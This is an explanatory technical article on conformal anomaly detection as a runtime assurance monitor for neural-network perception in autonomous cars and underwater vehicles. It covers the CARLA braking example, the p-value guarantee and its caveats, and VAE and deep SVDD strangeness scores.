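# Conformal anomaly detection as an assurance monitor for learned components in autonomous cars and underwater vehicles

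## What does an assurance monitor do, and why does a learned component need one?

An assurance monitor is a program that runs alongside a neural network in an autonomous car or underwater vehicle and reports whether the network's input or output can be trusted. Engineers add one because a neural network returns an answer for every input, including inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. One way to build such a monitor is conformal anomaly detection, which compares each new input with a stored sample of normal ones and flags it if it is stranger than nearly all of them. The method has a stated false-alarm rate, and much of the research concerns how well that rate holds on a moving vehicle.

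A self-driving car is a cyber-physical system (CPS), a machine in which software senses and controls a physical process. Its learning-enabled components (LECs) are the parts, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from data. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* explains that these components are used because the vehicles work in such uncertain surroundings that it is very hard to design a correct algorithm for every situation. Engineers instead collect examples and train a general-purpose network on them, but the examples can't cover every situation either.

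### A brake that works in light rain

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built an emergency braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car approaches a stopped car at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 m away. Twenty times a second, a neural network estimates the distance to the stopped car from a camera frame. A controller, trained by trial and error, uses that distance and the car's speed to set the braking force. The controller should stop the car 1 to 3 m short of the obstacle.

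The distance network learned from 8,160 images. CARLA has a rain setting that runs from 0 to 100, and all of these images came from settings between 0 and 20. In testing, the network was off by 0.56 m on average, hardly worse than the 0.54 m on its training images. In one run within the familiar range, the car started 97.56 m away at 96.84 km/h and stopped seven seconds later, 1.98 m short of the other car. In another run the rain setting climbed past 20 after two seconds. The error in the estimated distance grew to almost 11 m, the controller failed to stop the car, and the two cars collided. (The rain in this simulation is only a visual effect. The road was no more slippery than before, so the fault lay entirely in the distance estimate.)

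The figure of 0.56 m was correct. It is an average over images from the same source as the training images, and it estimates how well the network will do on more images of that kind. The test images included no heavy rain, so heavy rain could not have raised the average. Testing on ten times as many images from the same range would have made the estimate more precise but given no information about the collision.

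Real driving data have the same gap. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that clear daytime scenes dominate the large datasets commonly used to train object detectors, and that bad weather is comparatively rare in them. Current driving models also remain sensitive to what the camera misses. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) tested two such models, AutoVLA and Qwen-Drive, on real night recordings with the hazard in the car's path hidden in the images. Collision rates rose by 4.4 and 9.0 percentage points. In rain, the change in collisions was not statistically significant, but the test covered only 186 scenes. The experiment tested a blocked view rather than unfamiliar weather, but the crashes come about as in the braking example, with the model producing a confident plan from a bad image.

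Broader training may shrink the problem. *MetricAnything* (2026) describes a large model that estimates depth from images, trained on a wide mixture of sources, and reports that the model stays reliable at night and in rain or fog. The paper supports this with example pictures and a video, which are weaker evidence than an error rate. Even a model that handles fog well will be unreliable in some other conditions that its training data didn't cover.

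### Why the network's own confidence is a poor warning

The braking network outputs only a distance, so it lacks the simplest form of warning, a confidence figure of its own. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) point out in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* that networks that predict a quantity normally give no such figure.

The last step of a classification network, the softmax, turns the class scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so they look like probabilities. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, note that the largest of these numbers is often higher than the true probability that the network is right. Warnings against reading it as that probability are common, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal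 Classification)* (2026) collects examples going back to 2016.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a classifier can be almost certain about inputs far from its training data. The proof covers classifiers built from ReLUs, units that pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line. When almost any input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The class scores then keep changing at different rates, so the gap between the leading score and the others grows without limit and the softmax confidence approaches 100%. Therefore, no method that looks only at the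 classifier's output can pick out these inputs.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because the proof needs inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values are bounded. For a camera, the theorem explains why high confidence on strange inputs is unsurprising, but it does not prove that it must occur.

Even a network with a proper uncertainty estimate can be overconfident when its inputs differ from its training data. Gustafsson and colleagues tested ten methods of estimating uncertainty on eight image datasets with such a shift. In one, for instance, the satellite images for training and testing come from different African countries. Each method had to give an interval that contains the true value 90% of the time. All ten did well without a shift but became highly overconfident on many of the shifted datasets. The images were small and none came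 from driving, so the size of the effect may not carry over to cars.

Conformal prediction was among the methods that failed. Its guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the examples does not change their joint distribution, and a shift between training and use breaks that assumption. A conformal anomaly detector starts from the same assumption but reports evidence that it has been broken.

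### What goes in, what comes out, and what the vehicle does about it

Vanderbilt University describes assurance monitoring as developing mechanisms that help judge how much confidence an LEC deserves while it runs inside a system such as a car. In the braking example, the monitor receives each camera frame at the same time as the distance network. It holds a summary of normal data, fixed before the drive. It outputs a number for how strange the recent input is and decides whether to raise an alarm. It has no access to the true distance, so it can't compute the network's error. An alarm means that the error may now be much larger than testing suggested.

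Other monitors use the network's output as well as its input, including some versions in the dissertation *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. For a classifier such as a traffic-sign reader, Boursinos and Koutsoukos's monitor computes the set of labels that are plausible at a chosen error rate. If the set has one label, the monitor accepts it. If it has several, the monitor rejects them and raises an alarm. An empty set means that no label is probable, perhaps because the input is unlike the training data, and the vehicle may need to react differently.

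The monitor only raises an alarm, so something else must act on it. Cai and Koutsoukos have in mind a switch to a different controller or to human supervision. The vehicle can also slow down. The right response depends on how much time is left. A car at 97 km/h covers 100 m in under four seconds, which gives a driver who was looking elsewhere little time to react. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the general pattern for aircraft, which is to leave the LEC unchanged, even though it may behave unexpectedly, and surround it with monitors that hand control to a safe alternative when its behaviour looks wrong.

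Researchers have tried the pattern on a small test aircraft. *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), from the US defence department's research agency, DARPA, describes taxiing trials with Boeing. When noise or an obstruction spoiled the camera feed, the safety software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. The software also found a route around an obstacle that appeared on the runway.

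Cars on public roads already have a system similar to an assurance monitor. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, includes a "degradation detection system" for poor visibility. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began looking into how the software handles poor visibility, and in March 2026 it opened an engineering analysis of whether the system detects the problem and alerts the driver in time (NHTSA, 2026). Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports nine incidents that may be connected, one of them fatal, and six more crashes under examination. In several of the crashes the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, much like the simulated collision in the rain. Tesla's analysis found that an update to the detection system might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents.

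### Four demands on the monitor

A useful monitor must raise few false alarms. A camera running at 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour. A monitor that checks each frame separately and raises a false alarm on one normal frame in a thousand would interrupt the drive 72 times in that hour. Cai and Koutsoukos reject single-frame alarms as oversensitive and combine evidence from several frames.

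It must also miss few foreign inputs and detect them quickly. The detection delay is the time from when the inputs become foreign to when the alarm sounds. In their braking simulation, Cai and Koutsoukos kept the average delay below one second, but at its initial speed the car travels 27 m in that time. These three demands conflict. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and waiting for more frames makes detection more reliable but lets the vehicle travel further before the alarm.

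Finally, the monitor must finish processing each frame before the next arrives. In the braking system, it has 50 milliseconds, and the distance network needs only about 4. Cai and Koutsoukos ask that the monitor use about as much time and memory as the network it watches. This rules out some natural designs, such as searching the whole stored training set for the images most like the new one.

### When is an input foreign?

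An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data. This definition is hard to apply to camera images because a single frame holds thousands of pixel values, and nobody can say which combinations of them count as familiar. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) argue in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* that OOD data typically arise because the conditions or surroundings were different, and that a small number of variables, such as rain intensity or the type of scene, can describe those. They therefore count an input as OOD if the variables behind it lie outside the distribution that produced the training data. In the braking example, every frame with a rain setting above 20 is OOD, regardless of how it looks.

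But the monitor receives only the pixels, and a frame at setting 21 looks almost the same as one at 19, even though only the first counts as OOD. Cai and Koutsoukos concede that some changes in conditions affect the data too little to detect. They therefore redefine the task as measuring how much the conditions have changed the image and raising an alarm when that change exceeds a threshold.

The monitor can also score frames as strange when the conditions are ordinary. In one of the normal braking runs, a speed-limit sign came into view. The model that computed the strangeness reproduced the sign badly, so the frames scored as strange until the car had passed it. The frames were ordinary as judged by the rain setting, but someone who counted road signs among the conditions might have called them foreign. In a simulator, the experimenter chooses the list of variables and knows their values.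 A real road has no such list, so someone has to choose the variables, and that choice determines which alarms count as false.

The wider literature also uses "OOD" inconsistently. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) found the term applied to anything from a change of lighting to a kind of object new to the network. They propose keeping it for unfamiliar inputs that fall within the conditions for which the designers built the system. Under that definition, heavy rain would be a breach of operating conditions, not an OOD case, for a car whose makers had approved it only for light rain, and a rain sensor might detect it more simply than a neural network. They also separate unfamiliar inputs from inputs on which the network fails, since a network can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar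 one.

### Where the work came from

Much of this research grew out of Assured Autonomy, a programme that DARPA (2017) announced in August of that year. Its manager, Sandeep Neema, argued that existing safety standards were designed for human operators and for systems that stop learning once in service. Proving safety by counting accidents was impractical because it would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades, and simulation gave little confidence about rare disasters. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* sets the goal of "continual assurance", in which engineers make a provisional safety case at design time, then use an assurance monitor to help them check and update it while the system runs.

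Gabor Karsai has led a project in this area at Vanderbilt University since 2018, according to the speaker's biography for *Tools for Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspects structures on the seafloor, which is why this literature covers underwater vehicles as well as cars. HRL Laboratories took a different approach, equipping a military off-road vehicle with a monitor that measures how far the system departs from a mathematical model of it. Most of the conformal work comes from Vanderbilt. *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) is an early example.

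Conformal methods are attractive because they let an engineer choose a monitor's false-alarm rate. The monitor scores how strange each input is and ranks that score against the scores of normal inputs held out of training. This rank is expressed as the conformal p-value. If the engineer chooses a false-alarm rate of one in a hundred, the test flags inputs that are stranger than about 99% of the normal ones. The engineer could instead look at some scores and pick a threshold by hand, but that threshold would not indicate how many false alarms to expect, and a new camera or a retrained model would need a new threshold.

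If the new input and the stored ones are exchangeable, the probability of flagging the new input stays at or below the chosen rate, however good or bad the score is. A poor score leads to missed alarms, which the method does not limit. The limit on flagging also applies to one input at a time, whereas successive frames from a moving car are closely related and have an obvious order. Cai and Koutsoukos combine several frames before raising an alarm, and they set the threshold for the combined evidence by searching for a value that keeps the average delay under 25 frames.

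## How does a conformal test turn a strangeness score into an alarm?

Conformal anomaly detection began as a tool for watching ships. The Baltic Sea typically holds 3,000 to 4,000 commercial vessels at a time, and according to *Anomaly detection in trajectory data for surveillance applications* only a few analysts monitor them. An unexpected stop or a departure from the usual route can point to smuggling, piracy or a coming collision. *Detecting Abnormal Trajectories in Surveillance Applications* (University of Skövde, 2024) gives the example of a ship that leaves its course because the captain has fallen asleep. The analysts can't follow every track, so they need software that picks out the odd ones without also picking out hundreds of ordinary ones.

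Laxhammar and Falkman (2010) used conformal prediction to detect anomalies in *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data*. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that compare a new case with past ones to give a model's output a stated error rate. Over the next five years, the two researchers used it to build a series of anomaly detectors, the last of which is used in the monitors for cars and underwater vehicles.

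### A score for strange tracks

The test starts from a nonconformity score, which measures how strange an example is compared with a set of other examples. Laxhammar and Falkman (2011), in *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance*, built theirs from nearest neighbours, and Guo and Bardera (2018) give the formula in *SHNN-CAD+*. To compare a ship's track with a stored track, the software finds the distance from each recorded position of the ship to the nearest position on the stored track, and keeps the largest of these distances. It does this for every stored track and adds up the distances to the few most similar ones. If a ship strays five kilometres from a busy lane, even its closest neighbours are about five kilometres away by this measure, so its score is high.

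The choice of score determines which anomalies the detector can find. Guo and Bardera note that this distance ignores the order of the positions, so it cannot distinguish a car driving the wrong way along its lane from one driving the right way. Laxhammar and Falkman had found that a plain distance in their own detector could miss a deviation that is large for a harbour, where ships keep close together, but small for open water, where they spread out. They therefore proposed a score that compares the density of tracks around a given track with the density around its neighbours.

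### The full test

A score of 10.4 means nothing by itself. To interpret it, someone has to know what scores ordinary tracks get, and the conformal test finds out by ranking. Laxhammar and Falkman, in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, set out the detector as a short algorithm:

1. Add the new example to the stored ones.
2. Take every example in turn, including the new one, and score it against all the rest.
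3. Count the scores that are at least as large as the new example's score, which includes that score itself, and divide by the total number of examples. The result is the conformal p-value.
4. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen threshold, ε.

Suppose the database holds 99 tracks and a new one arrives, so the detector computes 100 scores. If the new track has the highest score, its p-value is 1/100. If half of the 100 tracks score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 0.5 and it needs no review. The published version of the test breaks ties at random.

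The 99 old tracks must be scored again because the comparison is fair only if every example gets the same treatment. The new track is scored against the 99 old ones, so each old track must also be scored against 99 others, including the new one. Skipping this step has a slight effect with nearest neighbours but a severe one with a trained model. A neural network usually does better on examples it trained on than on new ones, so an ordinary new example would look strange next to them just because the network hadn't trained on it.

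An operator monitoring ships wants the alarm before a voyage ends, but testing a growing track repeatedly creates more chances for a false alarm. Laxhammar and Falkman solve this by requiring a score that never falls as the track gets longer. If half a voyage scores high enough for an alarm, the whole voyage would have too, so the early tests add no false alarms. A camera monitor lacks this protection because its score can rise and fall from one frame to the next.

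In the ship detector, the new track then joins the stored collection. Adding every track, including true anomalies, slowly fills the collection with the behaviour that the detector should catch, but adding only the tracks that passed the test biases it. As a compromise, Laxhammar and Falkman suggest that a person check only the alarms and leave out the confirmed anomalies. Guo and Bardera also propose retesting tracks that had no neighbours when first tested, because they may have several a month later.

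### Why the full test is too slow for a vehicle

*Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams* (2017) compares the work for each new example to leave-one-out, which repeats the whole calculation once for each item in a dataset, with that item removed. With the simulated braking system's 8,160 training images, the full test would need 8,161 scores for every frame, or more than 163,000 a second.

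Some scores can be computed partly in advance. A nearest-neighbour detector can store the distances between old examples and compute only the distances to the new frame, though that still means comparing each frame with the entire training set. The full test is impractical for a neural network because scoring one example against all the others means training the network on all the others, which would take 8,161 training runs per frame.

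Laxhammar and Falkman (2015), in *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories*, removed most of this work by splitting the normal data in two. Inductive conformal anomaly detection (ICAD) fits the scoring model on one part, the proper training set, and then keeps the model fixed. It uses this model to score the other part, the calibration set, once and stores the scores.

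When a new input arrives, the detector computes its score and finds where it ranks among the stored scores. Cai and Koutsoukos used the braking system's training images as the proper training set and collected another 2,040 images for calibration. At run time, their monitor needs to store only the fitted network and a sorted list of the 2,040 calibration scores. A computer can find a new score's place in that list with about eleven comparisons.

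The proper training set and the calibration set must not overlap. If the model had trained on the calibration images, their scores would be too low, and ordinary new inputs would rank as strange too often. With separate sets, the model has trained on neither the calibration examples nor the new input, so it treats them equally, which the full test achieves by recomputing everything. The proper training set may come from any source. A poor choice makes the score a worse measure of strangeness but does not affect the false-alarm guarantee.

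This separation also lets an engineer add the test to a detector that is already in service. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes software that takes an existing model, runs a held-out set of normal data through it, and returns p-values from then on. However, the engineer can't also use this calibration data to train the model. The p-values also change in steps whose size depends on the number of stored scores.

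Laxhammar and Falkman checked the inductive test on recorded vessel tracks and found that the share of tracks raising an alarm matched the chosen rate. The tracks were not labelled as normal or abnormal, so the result does not show how many real anomalies the test would catch.

### Why the false-alarm rate holds

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the examples leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but so do some dependent ones. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are dependent, since the ace of spades can't turn up twice, yet every order is equally likely. Frames from a drive are not exchangeable if rain starts halfway through, because the rainy frames all come at the end.

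Let n be the number of calibration scores, and let k be the number of them that are at least as large as the new score. The p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(n + 1)

and the detector raises an alarm when p ≤ ε. The added ones count the new example itself, just as the full test does.

The proof starts by ranking all n + 1 scores from largest to smallest, assuming for now that no two are equal. The same fixed model produced every score, so if the examples are exchangeable, the scores are too, and the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. If k scores are larger than the new one, its rank is k + 1 and its p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1). An alarm occurs only if the p-value is at most ε, which means the rank is at most ε(n + 1). There are at most ε(n + 1) such ranks, each with probability 1/(n + 1), so the probability of an alarm is at most ε.

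The number of places is a whole number, so the exact false-alarm probability is ε(n + 1), rounded down, divided by n + 1. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives this as the lower limit and ε as the upper limit. With 2,040 calibration scores and ε = 0.01, the probability is 20/2,041, or 0.98%. The bound ε is tight when the calibration set is large compared with 1/ε.

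Ties can only make alarms rarer, because a stored score equal to the new one counts towards k and so raises the p-value. Laxhammar and Falkman's version counts a random fraction of the tied scores instead. This makes the probability of an alarm exactly ε, but the same input may raise an alarm on one run and not on the next.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution, so an engineer doesn't need to know whether the strangeness scores of camera images follow a bell curve. The result holds for 19 calibration examples as well as for 19,000.

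### An example with 19 calibration scores

Suppose an engineer fits a model, runs 19 held-out normal images through it, and gets these sorted scores: 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.0, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.1, 3.2, 3.5, 3.7, 4.0, 4.4, 4.6, 5.1, 5.8, 6.3 and 7.9. The new image's score brings the total to 20, so every p-value is a multiple of 1/20.

| Score of the new image | Stored scores at least as large (k) | p-value, (k + 1)/20 | Alarm at ε = 0.05 | Alarm at ε = 0.10 |
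|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 11 | 0.60 | no | no |
| 6.0 | 2 | 0.15 | no | no |
| 7.0 | 1 | 0.10 | no | yes |
| 8.5 | 0 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| 850 | 0 | 0.05 | yes | yes |

At ε = 0.05 the alarm sounds only when the new image is stranger than all 19 stored ones, which happens to an exchangeable image one time in 20. Ranking discards how large a score is. In the last two rows, the scores of 8.5 and 850 have the same p-value because both rank first, even though one is a hundred times as large as the other.

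If the engineer sets ε = 0.01, the monitor never sounds an alarm, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, however strange the image. A single image can trigger an alarm at 0.01 only if the calibration set has at least 99 scores.

The figure of one in 20 is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress this limit in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, because a company usually has one calibration set and uses it for every later test. In the example, the monitor raises an alarm when an image scores above the highest stored score, 7.9. If 10% of all normal images score above 7.9, the monitor will raise false alarms on 10% of normal images for as long as it keeps that list. With 19 independent calibration images, the probability that the highest score is low enough to push the true false-alarm rate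 above 10% is 0.9^19, or about 13.5%. So about one engineer in seven would get at least double the 5% rate they asked for, and others would get far less than 5%. Bates and colleagues construct more cautious p-values that keep the false-alarm rate within the requested limit for a chosen share of such engineers, but these miss more anomalies.

Laxhammar, in *Anomaly Detection*, states the calibrated alarm rate for the online setting, in which examples arrive one at a time and are drawn independently from one distribution. An unlucky early batch matters less and less when the comparison set keeps growing, as it does in the ship detector, but its effect does not fade in a vehicle with a fixed list.

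### The guarantee covers bad scores too

The proof does not require the score to measure strangeness. If the model ignores the image and returns a random number, the new number is still equally likely to fall in any place in the line, and the false-alarm rate is still at most ε. But an image of thick fog also gets a random number, so the monitor detects fog no more often than it raises false alarms. A model that returns the same number for every image also satisfies the guarantee, but its alarm never sounds because every score ties and every p-value is 1.

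In a thesis on conformal anomaly detection, Smith describes this as the difference between validity and efficiency. The theory ensures validity, which concerns normal examples. Efficiency, the ability to give small p-values to abnormal examples, depends wholly on the score.

The usual measure of a score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal example. A score with a large area may still perform poorly at a strict threshold, because the area averages over all possible thresholds, whereas a monitor with ε = 0.01 uses only the extreme top of the range. Smith compares two hypothetical detectors with areas of 0.675 and 0.665, and the one with the smaller area is better at low false-alarm rates. In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) tested whole batches of examples at once and found that detectors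 with equal areas could differ by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they caught.

A score can also be excellent for its original purpose and still miss an enormous change. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulated pairs of numbers, x and y, that both average zero and tend to rise together, with y on average half of x. The score measured how closely y matched the value expected from x, which is the ideal score for predicting y from x. After 10,000 pairs, the simulation moved both averages from zero to 2. A test that accumulates evidence from the p-values detected this change with overwhelming evidence, passing 10 to the power of 255.

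Hallberg Szabadváry then tried a far larger shift, to an average of 20 for x and 10 for y. On a plot, the old and new data form two completely separate clouds. The p-values showed no sign of the shift, and the accumulated evidence shrank. Because 10 is half of 20, y still fitted x exactly as well as before, so the scores had the same distribution as before the shift. No later processing of the p-values could have detected the change, because they contained no information about it.

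Evenly spread p-values therefore do not prove exchangeability, even though exchangeability produces them. The missed shift left predictions of y as accurate as before, so the result matters much less to anyone who cares only about those predictions. A second score that measured distance from the centre of the old data would have caught the shift. Hallberg Szabadváry leaves open how often scores from neural networks have such blind spots, and suggests that perfect blind spots may be rare. Partial ones are probably more common, since any score that reduces an image to one number must give many different images the same value.

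### What happens without the correction

Some papers omit the "+1" from the p-value. Cai and Koutsoukos define the p-value as k/n, the share of calibration scores at least as large as the new one, and classify an input as an anomaly when this share is strictly below ε. They also state that ε is an upper limit on the false-alarm probability for any choice of score. This limit holds for the p-value with the "+1" but not, in general, for k/n.

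Their second experiment illustrates the difference. They trained a monitor for a car that steers directly from camera images, and randomly split 633 images into 506 for the proper training set and 127 for calibration. If ε is 0.01, the uncorrected rule raises an alarm when k/127 is below 0.01. This happens when k is 0 or 1, meaning the new image has the highest or second-highest of the 128 scores. For an exchangeable image, the probability of this is 2/128, or 1.6%. The corrected rule requires (k + 1)/128 to be at most 0.01, which is true only when k is 0, so its false-alarm probability is 1/128, or 0.8%.

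The uncorrected rule's false-alarm rate is therefore about one and a half times the stated rate, while the corrected rule's is somewhat below it. The excess is always less than 1/(n + 1), so it shrinks as the calibration set grows. With the 2,040 images from the braking experiment, the uncorrected rule gives 21/2,041, or 1.03%, which is negligibly above 1%. The excess matters when ε is small compared with 1/n. With the 19 scores in the example above and ε = 0.01, the corrected test never raises an alarm, while the uncorrected one does so whenever the new image is the strangest of the 20. Its false-alarm rate is 5%, five times the stated rate.

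Leaving out the correction also makes the p-value exactly zero when no stored score is as large as the new one. A p-value of zero would mean that a normal input could never score so high, which no finite sample can establish. A single zero also makes some methods of combining evidence from several frames give an infinite result.

These figures describe the rule for a single image. Cai and Koutsoukos do not raise an alarm based on a single image in either experiment, so the missing correction does not directly determine the number of false alarms they report. It does make their p-values slightly too small, and it means the formal bound applies to a slightly different formula from the one they use.

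### Three readings of an alarm

Cai and Koutsoukos list three possible explanations for a p-value below ε. The input may be a rare example from the same distribution as the training data, it may be out-of-distribution, or the data may never have met the statistical assumption.

ε limits false alarms, which occur when the test flags rare but normal inputs. Smith distinguishes unusual behaviour that is still part of normal life from true anomalies, but ranking inputs by strangeness can't separate the two because both rank among the strangest.

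The monitor is meant to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The p-value measures only how strange an input is by the chosen score. It doesn't identify the cause, which could be fog, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar road.

The remaining explanation is a fault in the test itself. If all the calibration images come from one sunny afternoon, ordinary images from a cloudy morning will rank high in strangeness, even if the vehicle's network trained on thousands of cloudy scenes. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that data recorded over time generally depend on what came just before, which breaks the symmetry that the proof needs. A single alarm can't reveal this problem. But if the monitor flags 8% of inputs over a series of drives in conditions known to be normal, when ε is 0.01, the calibration data or the assumption of exchangeability is probably at fault.

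A p-value of 0.01 means that a normal input would have a 1% chance of looking at least this strange, not that this input has a 1% chance of being normal. The two probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose a vehicle receives 10,000 inputs, of which 10 are foreign, and the monitor catches all 10 at ε = 0.01. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 normal inputs, so only about 9% of its alarms are genuine even though its false-alarm rate is the promised 1%.

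The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard way to limit the share of false alarms among all alarms. It sorts the p-values of a whole batch and sets a common threshold that depends on how many small ones the batch contains. Hennhöfer and colleagues applied it to a public space shuttle dataset with 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 20% false alarms. Of the alarms raised, 18% were false, and the detector caught 99% of the anomalies. The share of anomalies caught depends heavily on how many the batch contains. Hennhöfer and Preisach calculate that with 1,000 calibration scores, a batch of 1,000 inputs and a target of 10%, even a detector with a perfect strangeness score would catch only about 3% of the anomalies if there were five, but all of them if there were ten. A moving car also can't wait for a batch to fill. Some versions of the procedure handle inputs one at a time, but they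 are more conservative because each decision is made before the later p-values are known.

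## How is the strangeness of a camera image computed in real time?

The conformal test needs one strangeness score per image, and the most direct way to compute it is far too slow for a car. In the ship detector, a track's score was its distance to the most similar stored tracks. In 2022, Cai and Koutsoukos timed the same kind of score on the braking system's camera frames. They added up the distances from the new frame to its ten nearest neighbours among the 8,160 training images:

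α = d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀

Each d is the straight-line distance between two images, with each image treated as a list of numbers. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours holds 150,528 numbers, and scoring one frame requires comparing more than 1.2 billion pairs of numbers. The median scoring time was 2.1 seconds per frame. In that time, about 40 more frames would arrive, at one every 50 milliseconds, and a car at 97 km/h would travel 56 m.

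Most monitors for camera images avoid this search by training a neural network on the normal images beforehand. The time to score a frame then doesn't depend on the number of training images, because the network's weights hold a compressed summary of them. This summary loses some information, and what it loses depends on the kind of network.

### Reconstruction error from a variational autoencoder

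A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Its first half, the encoder, takes an image x and outputs an average and a spread for each number in the code. The VAE draws a code z at random from these bell curves, and its second half, the decoder, turns z into a new image x̂. In the braking system, the code has 1,024 numbers, one for every 147 numbers in the image. The code is too short to store every pixel, so the VAE has to rely on what the training images have in common.

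Training maximises

L = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is large when the decoder closely reproduces the image from the codes drawn for it. In the second term, q(z|x) is the distribution of codes for the image x, and p(z) is a fixed reference distribution, usually a standard bell curve for each number in the code. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Subtracting it keeps the codes for different images in the same region, so that a code drawn near that of a familiar image still decodes to a plausible image.

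Cai and Koutsoukos trained the VAE on the images alone, without the distances. The score is the squared reconstruction error, which adds up the squared differences between the pixels of the frame and those of its reconstruction:

α = ‖x − x̂‖²

The reconstruction of a dry road nearly matches the original image. In heavy rain, the reconstructions lose details such as the water on the ground, and the strangeness score rises.

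Because the code is random, the same frame gives a slightly different reconstruction each time. The monitor draws N codes for each frame, decodes them, and computes a score and a p-value for each reconstruction. A martingale test then combines the p-values. In 2020 Cai and Koutsoukos treated the N p-values of a normal frame as independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. They withdrew that claim in their 2022 paper because all N reconstructions come from the same frame, while the calibration scores come from many different frames. For example, if N is 10 and a normal frame contains a shadow that the decoder draws badly, all ten reconstructions will probably get the shadow wrong, and the monitor will obtain ten small p-values from one shadow. Extra draws smooth out the randomness of the code without adding information about the frame.

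More draws take more time. In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos measured median times of 19 ms for N = 5 draws, 37 ms for N = 10 and 75 ms for N = 20. The last figure exceeds the braking system's 50 ms period, yet the paper describes the detectors' times as much smaller than the period and suitable for real-time use. When they repeated the measurements in 2022, N = 20 still took 65 ms. Unlike a simulator, a real car cannot pause while the monitor finishes a frame. Even the ten-draw version takes nearly ten times as long as the distance network, although the paper says the two should have similar requirements.

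Each reconstruction takes about 3.7 ms regardless of N, which suggests that the software generated them one after another. The draws are independent, so a graphics processor could probably decode them together in much less time.

This score typically fails by raising a false alarm over fine detail. The speed-limit sign in the normal braking run raised the score, though it had no bearing on the distance to the car ahead. Squared error counts every pixel equally, so lettering, foliage and sharp edges can outweigh everything else in the picture. For the same reason, a small foreign object can go unnoticed. A 20-by-20-pixel object covers 0.8% of the frame. If the decoder fills its place with plain road, the added error may be smaller than the usual difference between two normal frames.

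### Deep SVDD measures distance from a centre

A VAE is trained to reproduce images, and its use as an anomaly detector is a by-product. Deep support vector data description (deep SVDD) trains a network for the detection task itself. The network φ, with weights W, turns an image into a point in a space of fewer dimensions. Training moves the points for normal images towards a fixed centre c by minimising

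(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wₗ‖²

The first sum gives the average squared distance of the n training images from the centre. The second penalises large weights in all the network's layers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After training, an image's score is its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x; W) − c‖².

A network could meet this objective by sending every possible image to c, but it would then detect nothing. The designer prevents this collapse through the choice of centre and the structure of the network. Cai and Koutsoukos run the training images through the network before SVDD training begins, take the average of the outputs as c, and keep it fixed from then on. The network must also have no bias terms, which are constants added in each layer, because training could otherwise set all the weights to zero and produce c from the constants alone. When there are no bias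 terms, zero weights give an output of zero for every image, which is some distance from c.

Units whose output levels off are also ruled out, because a unit stuck at its limit acts as a constant. Cai and Koutsoukos state this rule, but their network uses exponential linear units, which level off when the input is strongly negative. It evidently didn't collapse, since rainy frames scored much higher than dry ones. Another team that built a deep SVDD monitor for comparison used leaky ReLUs, which don't level off in either direction.

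The SVDD network takes longer to train than the VAE. Cai and Koutsoukos first train an ordinary autoencoder for 350 passes through the data, copy its encoder into the SVDD network, and train that for another 250 passes. But at run time the monitor needs only one pass through the SVDD network, with no decoder and no repeated draws. The median time was 2.2 ms, one seventeenth of the VAE's time at N = 10 and less than the 3.9 ms the distance network takes.

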